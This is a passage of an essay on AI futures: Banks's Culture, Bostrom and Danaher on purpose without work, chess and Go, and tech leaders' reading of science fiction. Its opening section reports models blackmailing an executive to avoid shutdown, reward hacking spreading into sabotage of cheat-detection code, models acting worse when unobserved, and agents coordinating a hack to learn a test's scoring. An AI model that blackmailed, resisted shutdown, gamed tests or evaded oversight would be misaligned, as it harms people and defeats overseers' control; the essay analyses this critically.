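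This method avoids the humanoids' main fault, because today's models are good at understanding what people mean. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for Anthropic, gave sixteen models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

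These results seem to fit Bostrom's prediction that machines will try to survive, but the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would use blackmail in an ordinary office, but they show that training for helpful and honest behaviour had not ruled it out.

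Amodei's reply to the complaint that such experiments entrap the models is that ordinary training could contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues describe one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

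The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated nearly every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Amodei thinks that when a model cheats after being told not to, it decides that it must be a bad person and acts like one in other ways. He says the new instructions solved the problem, but 10–25% of the other misbehaviour remained. It is encouraging that such a simple remedy worked so well, but worrying that a sentence or two of instructions changed the model's character so much, and that nobody would have known without testing it.

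In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of supposedly separate agents had coordinated the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. They pursued this narrow aim through somebody else's property, much as one would expect from Bostrom's argument, and METR's explanation doesn't require that they hated people or wanted to rule them. But a single incident can't show how often this would happen, and these agents were in a test that asked them to hack.

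### From present systems to superintelligence

Developers would probably start from the methods used to build today's models, so the behavior of these models is relevant evidence. Highly capable models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make machines good. But changes in training can make the same model behave much better or worse, and this is evidence against the idea that every capable machine ruthlessly pursues a single goal.

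Good results would be harder to extend to a superintelligence than bad ones. Suppose a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a single failure. A standard statistical rule divides 3 by the number of tests to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000

A system that failed only once in ten thousand decisions could still fail a hundred times a day if it made a million decisions a day. That might be tolerable for an ordinary chatbot, but a single failure could do lasting harm if the system were powerful enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

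The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at distinguishing tests from real situations. It would also have options that no weaker system had, so its first real opportunity to take control could be a situation that no test had covered.

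Developers hope to get round this by examining what happens inside a model as well as what it does. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that is about to break. Researchers can already identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that correspond to ideas people understand, and can change its behaviour by activating some of them. They can check their interpretations of present models against behaviour that people can judge, but they would have much less to check against if a superintelligence had plans that nobody could understand.

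## Would people live well when machines do everything better?

Even if superintelligent machines looked after people and respected their wishes, people would still need something to do. Banks thought a contented civilisation had to balance freedom against the need to contribute, because people "hate to feel useless". Bostrom and the philosopher John Danaher have since asked what people could contribute, or enjoy, if machines did everything better. No such society has existed, but people have lived with unbeatable chess programs, received money without working for it, and lost their jobs.

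### Useful at second hand

Banks restricted work in the Culture to "something indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". Its citizens' education is most intense in their first 35 or 40 years, a tenth of their lives, and continues until they die. Part of it reminds them that equally worthy beings still suffer elsewhere and that earlier generations had to work for the Culture's comforts. Banks thought the Culture would become decadent without regular reminders.

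He didn't think play and study were enough. In his view, people who had escaped hunger, disease and fear would find it "a slightly empty existence" just to enjoy themselves, so they need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful". Gurgeh, the bored champion in *The Player of Games*, lends this view some support, since games alone don't satisfy even the Culture's best player.

But Contact is a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. Banks mentioned tens of thousands of species that might develop space travel. If there were 30,000, the Culture would have a billion citizens for each one, so hardly anybody could have a job helping them. Everyone else would feel proud of the work, much as taxpayers do of a successful space programme, but that pride wouldn't occupy their time.

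Citizens would have a better claim to Contact's achievements if they chose its missions. They did vote on the war with the Idirans, but Special Circumstances could not easily put a secret operation to a vote. Banks's answer therefore works best for the few people who join Contact, if the Minds really need them.

### When effort has no practical use

In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. The easier one, "shallow redundancy", arises when machines do all the jobs. People would still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn a language. Bostrom thinks they could live well if their culture and education prepared them for art, sport, nature and conversation instead of employment.

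"Deep redundancy" would remove the reasons for exercise and study too. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could put a new language straight into their brains. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental", because human effort would serve no practical purpose.

In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that practical needs, such as having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth, give a life its shape, as an exoskeleton does for the soft parts of an insect. He asked whether people without such needs would just become "contented pleasure blobs".

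His answer starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. He adds things worth taking pleasure in, such as beauty and truth, and then "artificial purpose". Golfers could carry the ball to each hole, but they have chosen a goal that requires them to use a club. People in a post-instrumental world could similarly choose goals that rule out asking the AI for help.

Bostrom suggests that other people can provide real goals for anyone who thinks invented ones are fake. If Ana wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ana herself to do something, no machine can do it for her. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but whoever asked for the speech wanted the speaker's own thoughts. Similarly, people can't keep up some traditions by having robots perform the rituals.

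Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of these solutions "a little gimmicky". In its example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a difference by preventing that sadness. The criticism is fair when someone adopts a wish only to give a friend a purpose. It is less convincing against the wedding speech, because couples wanted their friends to speak long before anyone worried about purpose in utopia.

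The number of real purposes left would then depend on how much people still wanted from each other. Bostrom accepts that AI companions might become more charming than most people. Greenberg had a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, and he wondered whether she would feel the same way a year later.

Hammerton makes the more basic objection that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against the intense and beautiful experiences he suggests might compensate for it. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which deep redundancy would prevent. Bostrom proposes that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this against rival theories.

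A great-grandmother may be too frail to help anyone but still delight in her family. Few people would call her life meaningless, which supports Bostrom's view. But she can also remember decades when others needed her, and someone born into a post-instrumental world would have no such memories.

### The case for a life of games

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, would prefer people to stop trying to be useful. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that paid work is bad as a system, even though some people enjoy their jobs. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everybody does, the result is insecure employment, bosses with arbitrary power and little time or energy for anything else. Danaher would therefore welcome automation. But machines able to replace the dull jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief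 of suffering, where many people find the most meaning.

John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) considers two ways people could live well when machines outperform them. In the first, people merge with technology to keep up. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still require them to work. He prefers the second, a "Virtual Utopia" in which people devote themselves to games.

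Danaher takes his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, rules that forbid the easiest way to reach it, and players who willingly accept those rules. Danaher adds that the outcome must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose, though the players' skills, friendships and disappointments are real. By this definition, a blacksmith who forges swords by hand is nearly playing a game already, because a machine could do it more efficiently, and the forging counts as work only because the blacksmith earns an income from it.

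Danaher also uses the blacksmith to argue that people flourish when they master something difficult for its own sake, and that needing to sell the result can force them to work faster and worse. He defends idleness too. Someone who avoids work today lives off other people's efforts, but in a fully automated society nobody would have to do that person's share. He admits that players might still want fame and status, which could distort games as money distorts crafts, but replies that removing the pressure to earn money would still be an improvement.

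The leading objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, though he agrees that games have value. In an earlier essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher explains Hurka's view that an achievement is greater when the goal takes a more complicated series of steps to reach. Winning at chess is therefore a greater achievement than winning a coin toss. But on his view, success in an equally difficult activity that produces a great good is worth more than success in a game, which is why medical researchers deserve more honour than athletes.

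Danaher replies that this kind of success makes most sense in an imperfect world. Nobody should preserve a disease so that someone can have the satisfaction of curing it. People may even have a duty to let machines take over, just as it would be wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars were much safer.

This is a good reply for a world with no great evils left, but the Culture's neighbours still suffer. A citizen who could help them but plays cards instead is the kind of person Hurka has in mind. If the Minds can help more effectively, the citizen has an excuse, but still no achievement to be proud of.

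Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023), in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, object to the virtual part of Danaher's utopia. Their objection draws on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures, which treats people, communities and nature as interdependent. They argue that living in virtual worlds would do unnecessary environmental damage, make relationships depend on technology and separate people further from nature. This argument is stronger against virtual reality than against games in general, since people can also play games such as football outdoors.

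### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines since the late 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ordinary phones can now beat his successors. Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of new players, so the figure doesn't show that computers made chess more popular, but they clearly didn't stop people from playing.

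The rating system that chess players use helps explain why. If an opponent's rating is *d* points higher, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d* ÷ 400))

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player's expected score is 0.5 against an equal and 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, against someone rated 800 points higher. An ordinary club player always had almost no chance against Kasparov but could still have an exciting evening against another club player. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, champions had to get used to being outclassed too. Amodei similarly observed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem particularly bothered by it.

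Machines also made people better at the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, four games to one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used another superhuman program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best alternative. By this measure, the quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but rose substantially after that victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

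Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move of a game scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves did. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, so the gap nearly closed:

0.61 + 0.60 − 1.11 = 0.10

The professionals might have memorised the programs' usual moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by looking only at the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the records. *Computers and chess masters* describes a related natural experiment, in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

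The new ideas had less effect on the beginning of the game. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied over 118,000 games played since 1600, concentrating on the first two moves. He found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" to openings, and that their variety has recently declined. The two results are compatible because Shin and colleagues looked at the first sixty moves. Players may be agreeing on how to start while exploring more afterwards.

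Lee had said that AlphaGo made him realise he must study Go more, but in November 2019 he retired at 36. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) credits him with 18 victories in international competitions over a 24-year career. He told a South Korean news agency that even if he became the top player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Still, being outclassed probably hurts people most when they have built their lives on being the best.

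Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive much more advanced technology. If scientists could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each could lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. Chess offers some reassurance, because many spectators seem to enjoy watching games while a computer shows who is ahead. But the computer can't predict which player will blunder in the next ten minutes, so chess doesn't show whether people would still enjoy watching if it could.

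Games are also unusually easy to protect from machines, because the rules can ban them. Chess players compete with other people, and using a computer during a game is cheating. A patient, though, wants the best diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, and would object if the doctor accepted unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the challenge. The chess and Go evidence therefore supports Danaher's claim that people can enjoy games that machines play better, but it gives little reason to think that people who want to be needed would be satisfied.

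### What people did with free money

Danaher also claims that basic income experiments show that people with a guaranteed income don't become idle and tend to invest in themselves and their families. One of the largest American trials had more mixed results. The research organisation OpenResearch ran it from 2020 to 2023 with 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, all with low or modest incomes. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments were worth about 40% of the average household's income.

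The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and slightly fewer of them had jobs. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no clear improvement in job quality and no significant increase in education overall, although some younger recipients may have studied more. Stress and mental health improved during the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

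Most recipients kept working nearly as much as before, but most didn't use their free time to improve themselves. Danaher can accept this more easily than most defenders of basic income, because he sees nothing wrong with leisure. The fading benefit is a bigger problem for anyone who expects money alone to make people content, though the pandemic, inflation and the approaching end of the payments may have affected the results.

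The trial is weaker evidence about life without work than its length might suggest. Few people could live on $1,000 a month, and anyone who left a good job would have had to find another when the money stopped. The recipients also lived among people with jobs, so someone who took a Tuesday off may have found all their friends busy, which wouldn't happen in a society without work. A permanent income for everybody might change habits that three years of payments to a few people could not.

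### What people lose with a job

People who lose their jobs usually become less satisfied with their lives, and lost income is only part of the reason. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed working-age men in Germany over several years and reported in 1998 that unemployment reduced the men's satisfaction much more than the drop in income could explain.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money more directly in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, published in 2022. They offered one group paid work, gave a second group the same amount of money without work, and used a third for comparison. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than money alone did. When the researchers offered temporary unpaid work, 66% of those who had been working were willing to do it.

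This is perhaps the best evidence that Banks was right about people hating to feel useless. It also offers some hope that Bostrom's artificial purposes could work, because the researchers had created the jobs for the experiment. But the refugees had very little else to do, and they had no reason to think a machine could do the work better. The benefit might have been much smaller if they had known nobody needed the results.

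A job can also organise the day. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed. The residents had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even after the library dropped its fees. Jahoda later argued that employment gives people a timetable, regular company, shared goals, a social position and a reason to be active. People can get all of these elsewhere, such as from a chess club or a choir, but a job supplies them without anyone having to arrange them.

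The unemployed don't necessarily have worse days, however. Andreas Knabe and colleagues reported in 2010 that unemployed people in Germany were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and felt worse during similar activities. But they had more time for pleasant activities, so on average they felt about as good over the day. People's ratings of their lives may partly reflect whether they think they are living as they should.

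Stigma would explain this well. A society that expects adults to work treats unemployed people as having failed, even if they lost their jobs because a factory closed. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they officially retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. If stigma is the main reason unemployment makes people unhappy, much of that unhappiness would disappear in a society where nobody worked.

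Retirement is the closest thing many people know to life without work, and many enjoy it. But retirees can usually feel they have done their share, and they have had decades to acquire skills, friends and a sense of who they are, often through their jobs. People who grew up in a society without work would have to find all of these in other ways, and would probably need them well before 65.

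## How AI developers have used these stories

Elon Musk expects work to become optional, the way growing vegetables is optional when the shop sells better ones. He recommends Banks's Culture novels, where work is also a hobby, to anyone who wants to picture that future. Other heads of AI and technology companies have praised Banks too. Judging by their own statements, they have mostly borrowed names from his novels or used the novels to illustrate what they hope AI will bring. Only Musk's interest in brain implants comes close to a plan based on the books, though it differs from what they describe.

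### Ship names and neural lace

SpaceX lands rocket boosters on barges at sea. In 2015, Musk named two of the barges *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in *The Player of Games*. The name of a third, *A Shortfall of Gravitas*, comes from a running joke in the series about how undignified ships' names are. Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* reports that he also named the office that manages his fortune Excession. These names show that Musk likes the books, but SpaceX was trying to recover its boosters before he named the barges.

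Neuralink, the brain-implant company Musk co-founded in 2016, probably owes more to Banks. Many people in the Culture have a neural lace, a fine mesh that grows inside the brain and links it to computers. The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) describes Neuralink as "directly inspired" by this device. Musk used Banks's term publicly in 2016, when he warned that people could become like house cats beside much cleverer machines and suggested adding a digital layer to the brain so that people could keep up. The Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias also connects his case for implants with the fear that AIs would treat people as pets.

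Musk took the idea of a neural lace from Banks, but the technology itself didn't come from the novels. In 2004, researchers implanted electrodes in a paralysed man's brain, and he used them to control a computer. The novels also don't support Musk's reason for wanting implants, because people with a neural lace are still no match for a Mind. In *Excession*, the Mind that reads people's thoughts without permission keeps a neural lace in its collection of torture instruments.

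Elon Musk may also worry less about the problem now. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (The Economist, July 2026), Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him of his old fear that people would be pet Labradors at best, and he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures."

### The Culture as a picture of the future

In June 2018, Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". By 2026 he was recommending the novels as a guide to what AI would bring. He told Minton Beddoes that they were the best "envisioning of an AI future" he had read. In a post on X that Diário de Notícias quotes, he gave similar advice while predicting that AI and robots would let everyone who wanted a penthouse have one. (A penthouse is the top floor, so this would take a great many buildings.)

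Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the novels in much the same way. Boucher and McAvan quote him calling them "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In 2020, he used the series to explain what the universe might look like once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. The word "formative" suggests that the books influenced his thinking, but in these remarks he doesn't mention any decision that they changed. Amodei likewise uses Gurgeh's victory to illustrate the appeal of the Culture's values, not as a plan.

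Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" in connection with a television adaptation of the Culture series that Amazon planned but never released. Diário de Notícias adds that Banks's Orbitals influenced Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, but does not quote him. Bezos wanted people to live in space before the first Culture novel came out in 1987. The Atlantic's *马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026), a review in Chinese translation, describes the speech he gave at his high-school graduation in 1982. A local newspaper reported that he hoped to build hotels, amusement parks and colonies for two or three million people in orbit. In 2019, Bezos credited the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who had designed space colonies in the 1970s.

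Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, chose *The Player of Games* for his online book club in 2015, but this doesn't show that the book influenced Meta's work on AI.

The supposed link between Banks and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is weaker still. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists Altman among Banks's declared readers, but on Altman the article cites only commentators who compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture. Diário de Notícias says that Altman refers to the Culture "implicitly" when he talks about abundance and optional work. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes had already predicted great abundance and very short working hours, so these ideas aren't evidence that Altman has read Banks.

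### How much Musk's forecasts owe to Banks

Musk predicted an age of abundance in the first two minutes of the interview and recommended Banks's novels about half an hour later, but he didn't say that the prediction came from them. He also praised the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted the Singularity, and said he wanted "the Star Trek, you know, Star Wars future". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that Musk had explicitly acknowledged getting his ideas about AI straight from Banks, but Musk didn't say that in the interview.

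Musk's argument that a curious AI would want to keep people around resembles Banks's argument about boredom. As with Altman, though, a resemblance alone doesn't show influence.

Musk's expectation of abundance does affect what he thinks people should do. He told The Economist that he couldn't stop the progress of AI even if he wanted to, and that if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". That position depends on something like the Culture being the likely result. Banks's novels may have made that result easier for him to imagine, but he didn't cite them as his reason for believing in it.

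Musk's practical proposals don't obviously draw on Banks. He suggested that the leading AI companies hold a safety call every week or two, let rivals test each new model for a week or two before release, and alert the government if a company refused to deal with a serious danger. He compared this to how the American film industry rates its own films for children. In the Culture, the Minds monitor one another, but Musk's plan relies on companies wanting to find fault with their competitors' products.

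### Whether Musk misreads the novels

In Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025), Tobias Carroll wrote that the best that could be said for Musk was arguably that he was a "bad fan" of Banks, the critic Emily Nussbaum's term for admirers who miss the point of a work. Carroll doubted that Musk had taken the right lessons from Banks, who had strong left-wing convictions and had destroyed his passport in protest at the invasion of Iraq. According to the Guardian, Banks never understood why right-wing readers liked novels that so obviously attacked their views.

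Minton Beddoes told Musk that Banks was a socialist with a very different political philosophy, and Musk replied that he wasn't sure he would entirely agree. He was wrong if he meant that Banks wasn't a socialist, but he had a point if he meant that he and Banks had more in common than she thought, since both looked forward to a world without money or compulsory work. She had also complained that humans in the Culture lack agency. Musk said that they have it "in their small way", which concedes most of her objection.

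The best defence of Musk is that a reader can share an author's goal without accepting the author's way of reaching it. Plenty of people want to abolish poverty and think Marx was wrong about how to do it. Musk can hope for the Culture's leisure and plenty while believing that private companies will get there sooner than socialists would. When he recommends the novels as a picture of the future, he means the kind of society they describe, and Banks's politics don't make him wrong about that.

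The defence doesn't work as well for Musk's 2018 description of himself, because the anarchists Banks described had broken away from companies as well as governments. Musk told The Economist that he needs voting control of SpaceX to invest five or ten years ahead without investors punishing him for poor quarterly profits. He wants to use that control to build settlements on the Moon and Mars. On Banks's account, people in such settlements would eventually throw the company out, although Musk's approach may suit a space company.

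Musk also said that controlling companies won't matter once AI is in charge. Even if that is true, the people who control those companies now will strongly influence which AI takes charge and what goals it has.

A broader criticism is that technology leaders mistake warnings for instructions. In Scientific American, Charles Stross recalled a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the "Torment Nexus" as a cautionary tale and a company proudly announces that it has built one. According to a review in The Atlantic, the historian Jill Lepore similarly thinks that Silicon Valley reads science fiction as a set of assembly instructions. One of the review's examples is Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, which Musk read when he was ten. In it, the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees a dark age of 30,000 years and founds a colony to shorten it to a thousand. Musk treats this as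 a story about one man's vision, although Seldon's plan depends on institutions that outlive him and on later generations who sometimes correct it.

Banks hoped that people might reach something like the Culture, so the "Torment Nexus" joke, about people building what a story warned against, doesn't fit it very well. The more reasonable complaint is that Musk has left out some of what attracted Banks to the Culture, such as common ownership.

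Readers may also find in these stories the views they already held. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* points out that the genre contains a very wide range of politics, so anyone who reads much of it will meet views they dislike. If billionaires conclude from it that billionaires are good, they probably wanted to hear that. Musk's enthusiasm for Banks is consistent with this explanation, since he has embraced the abundance in a socialist's novels but not the socialism. If the explanation is right, he might hold much the same opinions without having read the novels.

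### Ferguson's case against Banks

Ferguson blames Banks as well as his admirers. He criticizes Banks's politics, including his support for Scottish independence and for a boycott of Israel. He also finds the contrast between the Culture and its "Space Nazi" enemies crude, and says that a drone in *The Player of Games* talks like an insufferable Glaswegian undergraduate. Neither the political nor the literary criticism has much to do with AI, because a novelist with bad politics who writes bad dialogue can still be right about machines.

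Ferguson's remaining argument, which is more relevant, is that the Culture rests on four assumptions: AI produces limitless abundance, its priorities match those of many intelligent species, travel between galaxies is possible, and the universe contains many civilisations. He thinks the last two probably violate the laws of physics and the first two are very unlikely. But a society like the Culture on Earth wouldn't need aliens or starships. It wouldn't need limitless abundance either, because post-scarcity requires much less. That leaves whether AI would share people's priorities. Banks didn't simply assume that it would, since he thought careful design might help.

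In the subtitle of his column, Ferguson recommends the "messy, unintended consequences" foreseen by "science fiction's arch-realist" over Banks's effortless abundance. Expecting unintended consequences from any new technology is sensible, but Ferguson says he turned to science fiction because no previous invention had the potential to replace humans altogether. If that makes history a poor guide, a novelist whose stories resemble history isn't obviously a better guide than Banks.

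### How a vision attracts money

Companies also tell stories about technology that doesn't yet exist. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls these "sociotechnical fictions". Engineers, executives and investors present them through scenarios, prototypes and technical documents, so people don't recognise them as fiction as they would a novel. He considers AGI the largest of these fictions today.

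He argues that the vagueness of AGI helps it attract money. A company that promises a new insulin has a specific product to deliver, and if the product fails, the company will struggle to recover. AGI has no agreed definition or date, so investors can each imagine a different use for it, and a company that misses one target can choose another. He calls this "deep hype", because the promises extend so far into the future that nobody can check them now. The money pays for research and publicity, which make the vision more believable and bring in more money.

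This kind of promise suits venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of twenty companies. Nineteen fail and one returns fifty times the investment:

Total invested: 20 × $1 million = $20 million

Total returned: 1 × $50 million = $50 million

The investor makes a large profit although 95% of the companies failed. For a single company, the expected return is the chance of success multiplied by the size of the prize:

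5% × 50 = 2.5 times the investment

0.5% × 500 = 2.5 times the investment

If bad news cuts the chance of success to a tenth of what it was, a story that makes the payoff ten times larger can keep the investment just as attractive. Few payoffs sound larger than the transformation of civilisation. Investors who think the story is unlikely to come true may still invest if they believe the payoff would be big enough.

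Belsunces Gonçalves describes his work as theoretical and bases it on "a series of statements and documents" from leading promoters of AGI. Such material can show what they promised but not why investors paid, since some investors may have cared more about sales or test results. To find out how much the vision mattered, a researcher would have to compare companies that had similar products and prospects but made different promises about the distant future. Belsunces Gonçalves also doesn't address the influence of Banks, because he explicitly separates sociotechnical fictions from literature and film.

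The effect of a particular speech is just as hard to measure. In January 2026, according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), Musk told the US Secretary of War and senior Pentagon leaders, "We want to make Star Trek real". He was using fiction to sell a vision to officials with a very large budget. But SpaceX had been launching military satellites for years, and the Pentagon had practical reasons to buy from it regardless of the speech.

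### How a vision can narrow the choices

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan, argues that these stories also help companies politically. By presenting superintelligence as both dangerous and inevitable, executives seem indispensable as the people who can build it safely. Governments then concentrate on hypothetical future systems and neglect present problems, such as algorithms directing warehouse workers' movements. Researchers move to large language models because the funding is there, and other approaches to AI get less. The prediction may then come true because it attracted the resources.

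Musk's remark that he couldn't stop AI fits this argument, since he runs a company that is helping to speed it up. If enough people believe nobody can stop AI, they won't spend much time discussing whether to try.

O'Sullivan's policy examples are less convincing. He mentions President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government safety information, and the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for such models. In both cases, concern about future AI led to new duties for the companies that supposedly benefit from that concern. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the concern wasn't strong enough to keep even the order in force. O'Sullivan also doesn't measure whether attention to future risks reduced governments' attention to present ones. Some of the future risks have become less hypothetical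 since he wrote, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied executives' statements more systematically. He analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences. For example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" would count as both a promise of utopia and a claim that technology drives progress. He also recorded how the executives responded to worries about AI.

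He then gave each text two scores. In simplified form, one is the difference between its points for and against this trust in technology, and the other is the smaller total as a percentage of the larger:

| Example | Points for | Points against | Difference | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided text | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Text that argues both sides | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The points in the table are invented, but they show why he needed both scores. A small difference could mean that a text hardly discusses the subject, or that it contains strong arguments on both sides.

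The executives disagreed a good deal. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, their texts became more polarised and, on the whole, expressed more trust in technology. Pérez-Urbina also found that they often admitted a risk and then proposed more technology as the remedy. These findings support O'Sullivan's view that the discussion can leave out other kinds of solution, but not the idea that all AI executives believe in one doctrine.

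Fourteen texts over nine years is a small sample, so one unusually enthusiastic essay could noticeably shift the trend. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as rough guides for closer reading and makes no claims about how the texts affected readers or society. He didn't set out to trace where the executives got their ideas. His results therefore can't show that novels influenced the executives, or that the executives influenced policy.

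Boucher and McAvan connect the executives' visions with Banks's novels. They argue that technology leaders expect AI to cause job losses and social upheaval first and abundance later. The Culture gives them an appealing picture of the later stage, which can make the earlier one seem worth enduring. Boucher and McAvan call the novels "ideological readymades", meaning that people pick them up to explain or justify a vision. They don't think the leaders are simply trying to turn fiction into fact.

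In the July interview, Minton Beddoes asked Musk how people who lost their jobs would live, and warned him that the result could be revolution. He said the transition would be "a bumpy road", pointed out that nobody now misses the job of calculating bank interest by hand, and recommended the Culture novels. Those novels describe life after such a transition in great detail but skip the transition itself.

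Boucher and McAvan go further and argue that Special Circumstances appeals to technology leaders because it does bad things for good ends. This claim is more speculative because, in the remarks above, Musk and Hassabis praised the novels for their picture of life with AI, and neither mentioned Special Circumstances.

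## What studies show about stories and expectations of AI

Musk and Hassabis have named the novels they admire, but most people can't say where their ideas about AI came from. Researchers have tried to trace those ideas by classifying AI stories, surveying the public, and questioning people who have just read something about a machine. They have also begun to study whether stories influence AI systems, which learn partly from fiction. The evidence about AI systems is stronger in one respect, because researchers can train the same model twice on different text, which they can't do with a person.

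### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes and four matching fears. The last column of the table shows where Banks's and Vinge's novels fit in this scheme.

| Hope | Matching fear | In Banks and Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Culture citizens can choose to live for ever. Pham Nuwen, whom a Power rebuilds, can't tell whether his memories are real. |
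| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Culture citizens work only for pleasure, and the Minds don't need them. |
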